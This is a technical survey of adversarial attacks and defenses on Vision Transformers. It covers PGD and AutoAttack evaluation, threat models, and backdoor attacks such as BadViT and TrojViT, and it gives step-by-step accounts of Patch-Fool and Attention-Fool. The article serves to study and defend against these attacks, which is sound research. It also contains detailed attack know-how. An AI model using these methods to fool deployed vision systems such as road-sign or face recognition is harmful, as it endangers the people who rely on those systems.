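# Adversarial attacks and defenses on Vision Transformers: a taxonomy by attack surface, threat model and defense type

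## How a Vision Transformer works, and what an attacker may know and change

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is an image model that turns small squares of a picture into vectors and processes them with self-attention, a calculation in which each vector can use information from every other. ViTs classify photographs, find and outline objects, and are used in autonomous driving systems. An adversarial attack manipulates a model's inputs, training data or weights to make it fail in a way the attacker wants. The best-known kind changes an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the model's answer. Researchers had a working method for producing such images by 2013, seven years before the first ViT, so most of the vocabulary and many of the tools come from work on older models.

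Those older models are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the picture. The Transformer came from language processing, where it handles text as a sequence of word pieces. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The paper's largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, which was about level with the best CNN of the time. It needed some 300 million training images to do so. When trained on only ImageNet's own 1.3 million, ViTs trailed comparable CNNs.

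### From pixels to a class

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model cuts the photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called image patches. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² image patches of side P, so this photograph gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196, in a grid of 14 by 14.

Each image patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights, the linear embedding, to get a vector called a token. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original models, a token also happens to have 768 entries, while ViT-Large uses 1,024. The model adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector specific to one place in the grid. Without position embeddings, the model would give the same answer for an image if its patches were shuffled. The model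 also puts an extra token, the class token, at the start of the sequence. This token starts as a learned vector and doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

ViT-Base passes these 197 tokens through 12 layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small two-layer network that processes each token separately.

In the attention step, the model multiplies each token by learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence. This yields one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

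Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query. ViT-Base runs 12 of these calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer, so d = 768 / 12 = 64 and √d = 8. Suppose there were only three tokens, and one query had dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with their keys. Division by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the largest dot product rose from 16 to 32, its weight would climb to 0.94 and the other two tokens would nearly drop out of the average, an effect that some attacks exploit.

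After the last Transformer layer, a linear layer converts the class token alone into one score per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. The class token starts with no image content, so it gets all its information about the image through attention. This information can reach it within a few layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found attention heads that spread across most of the image even in the lowest layers of a ViT, whereas early layers of a CNN combine only neighboring pixels.

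### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Every step from pixels to logits is differentiable, so training can compute how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. An attacker who has the weights can use the same method to compute how to change each pixel to increase the error.

Write x for an image, y for its correct class, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct class less probability. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

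maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

with the further condition that x + δ is still a valid image. The solution is an adversarial example if the model now misclassifies it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated attack and defense as two halves of this one problem: the attacker picks the δ that raises the loss most, and the defender picks weights for which even that highest loss stays low. As written, the problem describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce one particular class.

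The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the change δ, as measured by a norm. Most work uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single color value. Color values usually run from 0 to 255, so budgets are written in 255ths. For example, ε = 4/255 allows each of the 150,528 values to change by up to four levels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

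No formula gives the maximum directly, so attackers climb toward it in small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name raises the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, with one entry per color value, and the sign keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The step size is α, and Proj moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. If a color value starts at 120 and its gradient stays positive, with ε = 4/255 and α = 2/255, the first step moves it to 122 and the second to 124. The third would move it to 126, but Proj returns it to 124. All the other values move at the same time, each in its own direction, and the attack recomputes the gradient before every step. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε.

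Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. PGD has proved less reliable for testing robustness than this conjecture suggests. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to its fixed step size and the usual loss function. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to one, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the model's overconfidence makes it look robust.

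Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, one attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one that needs only the model's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Results are usually reported as robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For all but two of more than 50 published models, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense and did not claim that it finds every weakness.

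### What the attacker may know and change

The budget ε is one part of a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and at which stage of the model's life cycle the attack occurs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge.

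An attack takes place during either training or deployment. During training, the attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the weights or the code. At deployment, the model is already trained, and the attacker acts through its inputs. The attacker may aim to violate integrity by making the model give wrong answers that suit the attacker. Other attacks target availability, slowing or denying service to other users, for example with inputs that require more computation. Attacks on privacy extract information about the training data or the model.

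The taxonomy has six entries under capability: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the inputs at deployment, control of the source code, the ability to send queries, and a restriction on whether the attacker may also set the labels of training images. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the whole system, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing about its interior. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a test against the worst case. Knowledge and capability are separate. In the standard white-box attack on an image classifier, for example, the attacker knows every weight but can change only the pixels.

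The effect of an attack on a ViT depends heavily on what the attacker can change. An ℓ∞ perturbation with a budget of 4/255 slightly changes all 196 image patches. An adversarial patch is a small region where the attacker can set the pixels to any value, for example with a printed sticker. If it measures 16 by 16 pixels and lines up with the grid, it replaces one image patch, about 0.5% of the picture, and leaves the other 195 unchanged. If it doesn't line up, it can overlap as many as four. The ℓ∞ budget rules out adversarial patches, and a limit on area rules out slight changes across the whole image, so resistance to one attack is not evidence of resistance to the other. Adversarial patches are also practical outside the laboratory. The NIST taxonomy includes black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition.

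An attacker who supplies some of the training data can plant a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and deployment inputs, because the attacker must first teach the model the trigger and later present it. However, an attacker who can alter the weights directly, such as the supplier of a pretrained model, can plant a backdoor without access to the training data. In this case the threat model must require that the model keep working on ordinary images. Otherwise the attack is trivial because, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out for image classifiers in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, an attacker allowed to retrain the model could simply train it to be inaccurate.

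An attacker who sees only the model's outputs cannot compute the gradient, but can estimate it from many slightly different queries if the service returns a probability for each class. Some services return only the winning label, which reveals much less. The natural limit on this attacker is the number of queries, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. The attacker can also avoid most or all queries by building the adversarial example on a surrogate model, which they fully control, in the hope that the example also fools the victim model.

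### Why a robustness figure needs its threat model

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained a ViT and a modern CNN called ConvNeXt on attacked images, a defense known as adversarial training. Each model has close to 90 million weights and begins with a few convolutional layers (a "stem") in place of its usual embedding. Singh, Croce and Hein used only ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 during training. They then used AutoAttack to measure both models' accuracy under three norms.

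| Allowed change | ViT-B with stem | ConvNeXt-B with stem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 75.9% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 54.7% | 56.1% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 56.3% | 49.1% |
| ℓ1, 75 | 32.1% | 23.3% |

The CNN is more robust by 1.5 points under the norm used in training, but the ViT leads by 7 points under ℓ2 and by almost 9 under ℓ1. A claim that one architecture is "more robust" therefore has to specify the norm. The size of the budget matters just as much. For the same ConvNeXt, robust accuracy falls from 66.9% at 2/255 to 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255.

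Even with the norm and budget fixed, measured accuracy depends on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16×16-pixel patches) with 74.7% accuracy on clean images. At a budget of 4/255, its accuracy is 52.2% under 100 steps of PGD and 49.7% under AutoAttack. Both figures are upper limits on its true accuracy at that budget, since a stronger attack could find failures that these missed.

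An ℓ1 budget limits the total change to an image but not its distribution, so an attacker may change a few pixels drastically or many pixels slightly. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the total fixed and added a cap on the change to any single value. They ran three attacks on a standard ViT-B/16 and measured success rates on images the model had classified correctly before the attack. Without a cap, the attacks succeeded on 63.5%, 71.1% and 76.0% of these images. With caps of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 respectively, the rates were 67.3%, 68.3% and 74.0%, so drastic changes to single pixels were mostly unnecessary. The first attack's success rate rose even though a cap only removes options, so its uncapped search must have missed adversarial examples that were within the budget.

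Attackers outside the laboratory need not keep within these budgets, or respect any norm. Rando and colleagues regard robustness within a norm as necessary but not sufficient, and useful mainly for comparing methods, though even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. The NIST taxonomy describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, among whose uncertain cases researchers found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimization. Reznik and colleagues also tested robust models beyond their budget, by generating images on which two such models confidently disagreed and asking sixty people to choose between the two candidate classes. Four models, including the robust ViT, each predicted an individual's choice about half the time, which is chance, on images built to set that model against another. The majority view of the other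 participants predicted it 85% to 87% of the time.

### Adaptive attacks

Defenses complicate the measurement further because they can stop a standard attack without removing the weakness. For example, if a defense inserts a processing step with no useful gradient, PGD stalls, but adversarial examples still exist and a better search method could find them. The accepted solution is to test the defense with an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack constructed after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model. If the defenders then change their method, the attacker has to start again with the new version. NIST's taxonomy classifies adaptive attacks as white-box because they assume knowledge of the defense.

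If a component has no usable gradient, attackers often run it as normal in the forward direction and substitute a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient. For a step that removes noise from the image, the substitute can often be a function that returns its input unchanged. If a component is random, attackers often average the gradient over many random draws so that the change to the image works on average across draws.

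A defense can pass a test labeled "adaptive" and still be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and broke all of them, although nearly all had been published with an adaptive evaluation. Those evaluations had typically reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks used existing techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

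That conclusion can now be tested. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the descriptions and code of published image defenses and had them write attacks. On real research code, the best agent broke 21% of 51 implementations. Another agent broke 75% of 24 defenses that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises, but only 13% of the real ones. These agents used language models from early 2025, so later agents may do better.

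## How the literature classifies attacks and defenses

Surveys of adversarial attacks and defenses group the same methods by different criteria. *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) compared six earlier surveys and found no common standard. ViTs add a complication because some attacks exploit parts that CNNs usually lack, such as the class token and position embeddings.

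*Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) builds a classification around those parts. The survey covers 706 papers on the safety of large models, including language models, image generators and agents, so ViTs are only one of its topics. Ma and colleagues published it as a 230-page monograph in September 2025 and last revised the online text in April 2026.

### The categories in *Safety at Scale*

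Ma and colleagues first divide adversarial attacks into white-box and black-box attacks, based on what the attacker knows. They then divide white-box attacks into three categories. Patch attacks concentrate the change in a small region of the image. Position-embedding attacks disrupt the model's information about where each token belongs, and attention attacks manipulate the attention scores. Black-box attacks either transfer from a surrogate model or rely on queries to the victim model.

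Categories of backdoor attacks depend mostly on the trigger. Patch-level attacks place it in image patches, while token-level attacks work through the model's tokens. Multi-trigger attacks plant several triggers in one training set. Data-free attacks use substitute images instead of the original training data.

The number after each category below is how many methods the survey's ViT table lists.

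| Category | What the attack exploits | Stage | Attacker's knowledge or access | Permitted change | Goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box: patch (2) | Attention's reach across the image | Deployment | Victim's weights | Any pixel values in a small region | Wrong class or more computation | Patch-Fool |
| White-box: position embedding (1) | Information about each token's place | Deployment | Victim's weights | Distortion of that information | Wrong output | PE-Attack |
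| White-box: attention (2) | Dot products of queries and keys | Deployment | Victim's weights | Adversarial patch or slight changes everywhere | Wrong class | Attention-Fool |
| Black-box: transfer (11) | Weaknesses that models share | Deployment | Surrogate's weights | Usually slight changes everywhere | Wrong class | Pay No Attention |
| Black-box: query (1) | The victim's answers | Deployment | Victim's outputs | Usually slight changes | Wrong class | Patch-wise Adversarial Removal |
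| Backdoor: patch-level (2) | Division into image patches | Before and during deployment | Training data or weights | Training images or weights, then a trigger | Attacker's class when the trigger appears | BadViT |
| Backdoor: token-level (1) | The sequence of tokens | Before and during deployment | Control of an added token | An extra "switch token" | Misbehavior that can be turned on and off | SWARM |
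| Backdoor: multi-trigger (1) | Learned links between triggers and classes | Before and during deployment | Training data | Several triggers in one dataset | Attacker's class when a trigger appears | MTBAs |
| Backdoor: data-free (1) | Attention to a trigger | Before and during deployment | Weights and substitute images | A few weights, then a trigger | Attacker's class when the trigger appears | DBIA |

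A table of defenses needs different columns from a table of attacks, because defense categories describe what the defender changes, not what the attacker knows, wants or may alter. For example, two adversarially trained ViTs belong in the same category even if one was trained on ℓ∞ attacks and the other on adversarial patches.

| Category | What the defender changes | Stage | Intended to stop | Example |
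|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2) | The weights, by training on attacked images | Training | Adversarial examples | AGAT |
| Detection (3) | Which inputs the system accepts | Deployment | Adversarial examples | ViTGuard |
| Robust architecture (5) | Mostly attention and the handling of tokens | Design, training or deployment | Adversarial examples | SATA |
| Purification (3) | The image, before classification | Deployment | Adversarial examples | DiffPure |
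| Backdoor: patch processing (1) | The image patches, by dropping or shuffling some at random | Deployment | Triggers | PatchDrop |
| Backdoor: image blocking (1) | Suspicious regions, by masking them | Mostly deployment | Triggers | Attention-guided masking |

Both categories of backdoor defense mainly concern the incoming image, but defenders can also look for a backdoor in the training data or the model. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list methods that remove suspicious training samples, reconstruct the trigger, or inspect and repair the trained model. They note that most were designed for CNNs and triggers with a fixed pattern. Ma and colleagues want future ViT defenses to combine such methods with ones that use image patches and attention.

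### What the counts measure

The ViT table lists 37 methods: 17 adversarial attacks, 13 defenses against them, 5 backdoor attacks and 2 backdoor defenses. Of the 17 adversarial attacks, 11 are transfer attacks and only one uses queries. The imbalance reflects where researchers have designed methods specifically for ViTs. Much of the work on transfer changes how the attacker computes gradients through attention or image patches, so a new architecture makes new methods possible. Pay No Attention, for instance, ignores the gradients that pass through the attention weights.

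Query attacks don't need this redesign. The one in AutoAttack uses only the model's outputs and runs the same way on a ViT as on a CNN, so a list of ViT methods can easily omit it. The single entry for query attacks therefore doesn't mean that ViTs resist them or that few people have tested ViTs with them. The two entries for adversarial training also leave out much of what researchers know about it, because general training recipes work on ViTs too. Singh, Croce and Hein used such a recipe to train the ViT whose robustness they compared with ConvNeXt's.

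The survey's table lists only three purification methods, but the accompanying text describes nine and calls the technique "model-agnostic". Several of the nine were built for image models in general. The survey's selection is small compared with the field. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning posted between 2021 and July 2024.

The counts also don't measure how well the attacks or defenses work. A category with eleven attacks may contain eleven attempts at a hard problem, or one effective idea and ten refinements of it. A category with two defenses doesn't necessarily offer less protection than one with five.

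Ma and colleagues point to a different imbalance, in the datasets. Researchers tested attacks on a wide range of data, including food photographs and a language benchmark, but tested defenses mainly on ImageNet and the two CIFAR datasets of tiny images. The survey concludes that attacks are more versatile and that defenses "struggle to generalize across different datasets". The second claim doesn't follow from the table, because a defense that nobody has tried on other data might work there or might fail.

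### Other ways to sort the same methods

Surveys differ even on how to divide attacks into white-box and black-box. *How Deep Learning Sees the World* (Costa, Roxo and colleagues, 2023) groups attacks by the attacker's capacity, meaning what the attacker can access. It starts with five levels, from full knowledge of the training data and architecture down to a fixed set of inputs and outputs, and then reduces these to two. It counts an attacker with access to either the architecture or the data as white-box, whereas NIST would class such partial knowledge as gray-box. The survey is not fully consistent, since its list of definitions reserves "white-box" for attackers with both the weights and the datasets.

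They also treat transfer differently from Ma and colleagues. They classify the momentum iterative method as white-box, although researchers developed this variant of the fast gradient sign method because earlier attacks did poorly in black-box settings. It requires a model's gradients, so it is white-box with respect to the surrogate and black-box with respect to the victim. If the *Safety at Scale* table classified attacks by access to the surrogate, 16 of its 17 adversarial attacks would be white-box instead of 5.

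Costa and colleagues sort defenses by strategy into six groups:

- adversarial training
- other changes to the training process
- supplementary networks
- changes to the architecture
- network validation
- purification

These boundaries are also blurry. Costa and colleagues define purification as using a generative model to remove adversarial changes. Defense-GAN does this, but they list it under supplementary networks, next to detectors. Their network validation group includes a tool for formally verifying a model's decisions and a study of how JPEG compression affects attacked images. The survey discusses ViTs in a separate section that mixes attacks with defenses, so it doesn't sort the ViT literature into its six groups.

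Xu and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by giving each attack four labels: whether it is targeted, what the attacker knows, what form the change takes, and what limits that change. A printed sticker and a faint ℓ∞ perturbation can then both be labeled "white-box" while differing in form. For defenses, they return to a single list of adversarial training, robust network design, input transformation, certified defenses, and ensembles of several models. Purification falls under input transformation, and detection has no category of its own.

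The NIST taxonomy also keeps its dimensions separate, and an attack can appear under more than one goal. Model poisoning, in which the attacker alters a model's parameters, has entries under availability, integrity and the supply chain. This structure makes it easier to work out which attacks a particular adversary could carry out, but it gives little detail about how an attack exploits a ViT. *Safety at Scale* puts Patch-Fool, PE-Attack and Attention-Fool in three categories, while under NIST's taxonomy they would all be white-box evasion attacks. NIST uses "evasion" for attacks that change a model's inputs at deployment.

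The two schemes differ most over defenses. Vassilev and colleagues name three classes that have proved resilient against evasion: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common answer) and formal verification. Of the 13 ViT defenses in *Safety at Scale*, 11 belong to other categories (detection, robust architecture and purification). This doesn't prove that those 11 fail, since the NIST list covers all kinds of models and at least one of the 11 uses smoothing. But Vassilev and colleagues do give reasons to doubt detection. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors, and later work found that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a defense against them.

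### Methods in doubtful categories

Most of the questionable placements in *Safety at Scale* occur because neighboring categories classify attacks by different properties. "Patch" describes the form of a change, while "attention" describes the part of the model that the attack exploits, and many attacks fit both descriptions. According to Costa and colleagues, Patch-Fool deceives the self-attention mechanism by changing a single image patch. *Safety at Scale* classes it as a patch attack, but it would fit equally well among the attention attacks. Attention-Fool is in the attention category even though it uses an adversarial patch.

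The backdoor categories are based on where the trigger acts, how many triggers there are, and whether the attacker needs the original data. An attack that places several triggers in image patches using only substitute images would belong to three categories at once.

**SlowFormer** pastes an adversarial patch onto images so that an efficient ViT processes more tokens than it needs to. Ma and colleagues group it with the patch attacks, which fits its form but obscures its goal. Most of the other white-box attacks in the table are meant to cause wrong answers, while SlowFormer can succeed even if the answer stays correct. The survey has a suitable category, "energy latency attacks", but only in the chapter on language models, where it contains seven methods.

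Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization*, treat attacks on efficiency as a separate class. They group SlowFormer, which adds a patch to the image, with DeSparsify, which slightly changes the whole image, typically by up to 16/255 per color value. The two attacks have the same goal and target the same three methods of saving computation, but a classification by the form of the change would separate them. Their definition of the class requires the change to be imperceptible, but SlowFormer's patch can be 64 by 64 pixels, which is plainly visible and covers about 8% of a standard 224-by-224 image.

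In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify energy-latency attacks as availability attacks. SlowFormer has the same goal but fits the category less well in what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues describe these attacks as needing only black-box access, but SlowFormer's attacker uses the model's gradients to design the patch.

**TrojViT** plants a backdoor by flipping bits in the model's stored weights. The survey's table classifies it as data poisoning, but this contradicts the survey's discussion of backdoors, which distinguishes data poisoning from training manipulation and parameter editing and credits TrojViT with reducing the number of bit flips needed. For language models, Ma and colleagues have a separate category called "parameter modification". NIST's equivalent is model poisoning.

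This error could mislead a defender, who might read "data poisoning", inspect the training images and find nothing because the attacker never touched them. Checking that the stored weights still match the original file would be more useful. DBIA also adjusts weights, but its own label, "data-free", doesn't indicate this.

RSPC trains a ViT so that corrupted image patches disturb its internal features less. Ma and colleagues list it under robust architecture, though it changes how the model learns rather than how it is built. They seem to group methods in this category by their focus on attention and tokens, not by the type of intervention. The category also includes SATA, which regroups tokens between the attention step and the small network that follows it, and needs no retraining. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, RSPC would count as a change to the training process. Moving it to a training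 category in *Safety at Scale* would leave four architecture methods and raise the number of training methods from two to three.

A certified defense proves, for a given image, that no change within a stated limit can alter the prediction. The ViT part of *Safety at Scale* has no category for such defenses. Its nearest entry is FViT, which adds random noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Safety at Scale* lists FViT under robust architecture, but purification defenses use much the same components. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that combines a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier to obtain certified robustness. FViT could therefore be classified as a robust architecture, a purification defense or a certified defense, depending on whether the criterion is the model's design, the treatment of the image or the type of guarantee.

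Costa and colleagues don't have a certified category either, although their ViT section describes Smoothed ViT, which classifies many narrow strips of an image and takes a vote. Xu and colleagues do separate certified defenses from those that rely on "observed performance to infer robustness". AutoAttack's result for an ordinary defense is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, whereas a certified accuracy is a lower limit that no attack within the stated threat model can reduce.

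## White-box attacks: one patch that captures the model's attention

In 2021 several groups tested ViTs with attacks developed on CNNs and mostly found the ViTs harder to fool. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, ViT-S/16 kept a robust accuracy of 48.1%, while a version of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, kept 13.2%. Color values run from 0 to 1 in this test, so the budget is about a quarter of one of the 255 levels in an ordinary image file. Nearly all of the advantage was against changes too small for such a file to record, because ViT-S/16 fell to 0.5% at 0.005, a little over one level, and no model exceeded 0.1% at 0.01.

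Shao and colleagues traced the difference to fine detail, such as sharp edges and speckle. They split PGD's perturbations into a coarse part and a fine part and added each to the image separately. With a budget of 0.01, the coarse part left accuracy at 55.8% for ViT-B/16 and 59.0% for the ResNet, while the fine part left it at 33.4% and 3.3%. ViTs seem to rely less on fine patterns, which help with classification but are easy to disturb. Consistent with this, putting a CNN in front of ViT-B/16 raised accuracy on clean images but lowered robust accuracy.

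Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also concluded that ViTs were more robust overall, though their detailed results are mixed. Under ℓ∞ PGD with a budget of 1/255, the smallest ViT did best, but the ResNets matched the largest ViT and beat ViT-B/16. An attack that changes a few pixels by as much as necessary fooled every model on every image.

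The models in these comparisons differed in more than architecture. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the ViTs were often much larger and trained differently. They paired ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT of similar size trained only on ImageNet, with the images heavily altered at random. Both models reached about 77% accuracy on clean images. With a perturbation budget of 0.001, DeiT-S led by only 22.1% to 17.8%, and at 4/255 both fell to zero.

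Bai and colleagues then trained both models on attacked images. AutoAttack at 4/255 left DeiT-S with 35.50% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 26.41%. The gap came from the activation function, which a network applies to each number between its layers. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while ViTs use GELU, which is smooth. A ResNet-50 with GELU reached 35.51%.

They found much the same with adversarial patches. Under an attack that pasted four textured patches over up to 10% of the image, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of images correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of DeiT's image alterations, one of which pastes pieces of one photograph into another, raised its accuracy under attack to 52.4%.

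Shao and colleagues replied that a single training setup can favor one architecture, and they kept to published models, each tuned by its own designers. Their comparison is useful to someone choosing between two published models, who needs to know how those models perform, whatever the reason. Bai and colleagues have the better test of whether attention itself protects a model, and their results suggest that most of the protection came from training.

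### Patch-Fool

Most of these tests spread a slight change over the whole image. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for changes that would make ViTs the weaker models. Their attacker knows all the weights and can change the pixels of one image patch by any amount, but must leave the other 195 patches unchanged. They reasoned that a patch in a ViT is like a word in a language model, and swapping single words was already known to fool language models.

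The attack first picks the image patch. For each token j, it adds up the attention that j receives from every token i in every head h of one layer:

s(j) = Σₕ Σᵢ a(h, i, j)

Here a(h, i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j in head h. The attack selects the patch with the highest total in the fifth layer, because in later layers each token contains so much information from other tokens that it no longer represents one place in the image.

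The attack then optimizes the pixels to raise two quantities together:

J = L + α Σₗ Aₗ

L is the ordinary classification loss, Aₗ is the total attention that the chosen token receives in layer l, and α is 0.002. The idea is that a token with wrong content does more damage if the other tokens also attend to it.

The two goals can conflict, because a pixel change that draws more attention may also make the correct class more likely. For each layer, the attack therefore computes the dot product of the two gradients and, if it is negative, removes the part of the attention gradient that opposes the classification gradient. Suppose there are only two pixel values, with a classification gradient of (1, 0) and an attention gradient of (−3, 4). Their dot product is −3, so the attack changes the attention gradient to (0, 4), which still draws attention but no longer lowers the classification loss.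 The attack repeats the update 250 times.

This correction is essential. On DeiT-B, robust accuracy under the attack was 22.12% without an attention term and 18.95% with the corrected one. When Fu and colleagues added the two losses without the correction, robust accuracy was 63.46%, so the uncorrected term made the attack much weaker than leaving the term out.

On 2,500 ImageNet images, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy 16.31 points below ResNet-50's when one image patch was attacked. The same DeiT-S was 18.70 points more accurate than ResNet-50 under PGD with a budget of 0.001 (53.70% to 35.00%), and 3.38 points more accurate on clean images. To attack the ResNet, which has no attention, Fu and colleagues chose the square whose pixels had the largest gradients. In a separate test with only the classification loss, robust accuracy was 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50, a slightly larger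 gap of 17.75 points.

The attention-based parts of Patch-Fool account for little of this damage. An attack using a randomly chosen image patch and only the classification loss cut DeiT-S's accuracy from about 80% to 7.41%. Choosing the most attended patch lowered it by about one more percentage point. On ResNet-50, by contrast, choosing the location carefully lowered robust accuracy from 31.57% to 24.00%. DeiT-S fails mainly because the attacker fully controls one token, and which token it is matters little.

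Two variants show where the ranking changes. Sparse Patch-Fool limits how many pixels may change and learns which ones to change. Mild Patch-Fool limits how much each color value may change. The table gives robust accuracy from Fu and colleagues' tests.

| Permitted change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels in one image patch | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| About 250 pixels in one image patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
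| About 250 pixels anywhere in the image | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| One image patch, up to 8/255 per value | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One image patch, up to 32/255 per value | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| One image patch, up to 128/255 per value | 14.5% | 24.6% |

The ViT does worse than the ResNet only when the change is both concentrated and strong. If the attacker scatters the same 250 pixels over the image, the ResNet loses nearly all its accuracy, while DeiT-S keeps a little.

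Bai and colleagues' patch test had favored the ViT even though it let the attacker cover about twenty times as much of the image as Patch-Fool does. A likely reason is that their attack built patches from a fixed dictionary of textures, while Patch-Fool adjusts every pixel in its patch by gradient. A stronger search might have lowered DeiT-S's accuracy well below 47.7%.

Fu and colleagues also attacked small models trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. This training raised robust accuracy against one attacked image patch from 4.01% to 22.48% for DeiT-Ti, and from 12.66% to 23.48% for ResNet-18. With two attacked patches, DeiT-Ti's accuracy fell to 6.25%. Training on small perturbations therefore helped against patch attacks, but much less than it helped against PGD.

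### Attention-Fool and the flat parts of softmax

Patch-Fool's attention term added only about three points on DeiT-B. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on how gradients pass through softmax.

The output of an attention step is AV, the attention weights multiplied by the values. A change to the image can affect this product in two ways:

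∂(AV) = (∂A)V + A(∂V)

The term (∂A)V is the effect of shifting attention between tokens, and A(∂V) is the effect of changing what the tokens contain. Lovisotto and colleagues measured both on real images. In most layers, the attention term was typically about one-twentieth the size of the content term, though the gap was smaller in the last few layers. An attack that follows the total gradient therefore mostly changes the content of its token, as if the attention weights were nearly constant.

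The attention term is small because softmax is almost flat when a weight is close to zero or one. If a token has weight a, raising its logit (its score before softmax) changes the weight at a rate of a(1 − a). If a query gives all 197 tokens the same logit, each receives about 0.5% of the attention, and the rate is only 0.005. Raising one logit by 1 lifts that token's share to 1.4%, which hardly affects the output. Raising it by 5.3 gives the token about half of the attention, because e^5.3 ≈ 200 and the other 196 tokens contribute 1 each. Raising it by 10 gives the token about 99%. Capturing the attention is thus possible, but the gradient at the starting point is too small to indicate this clearly.

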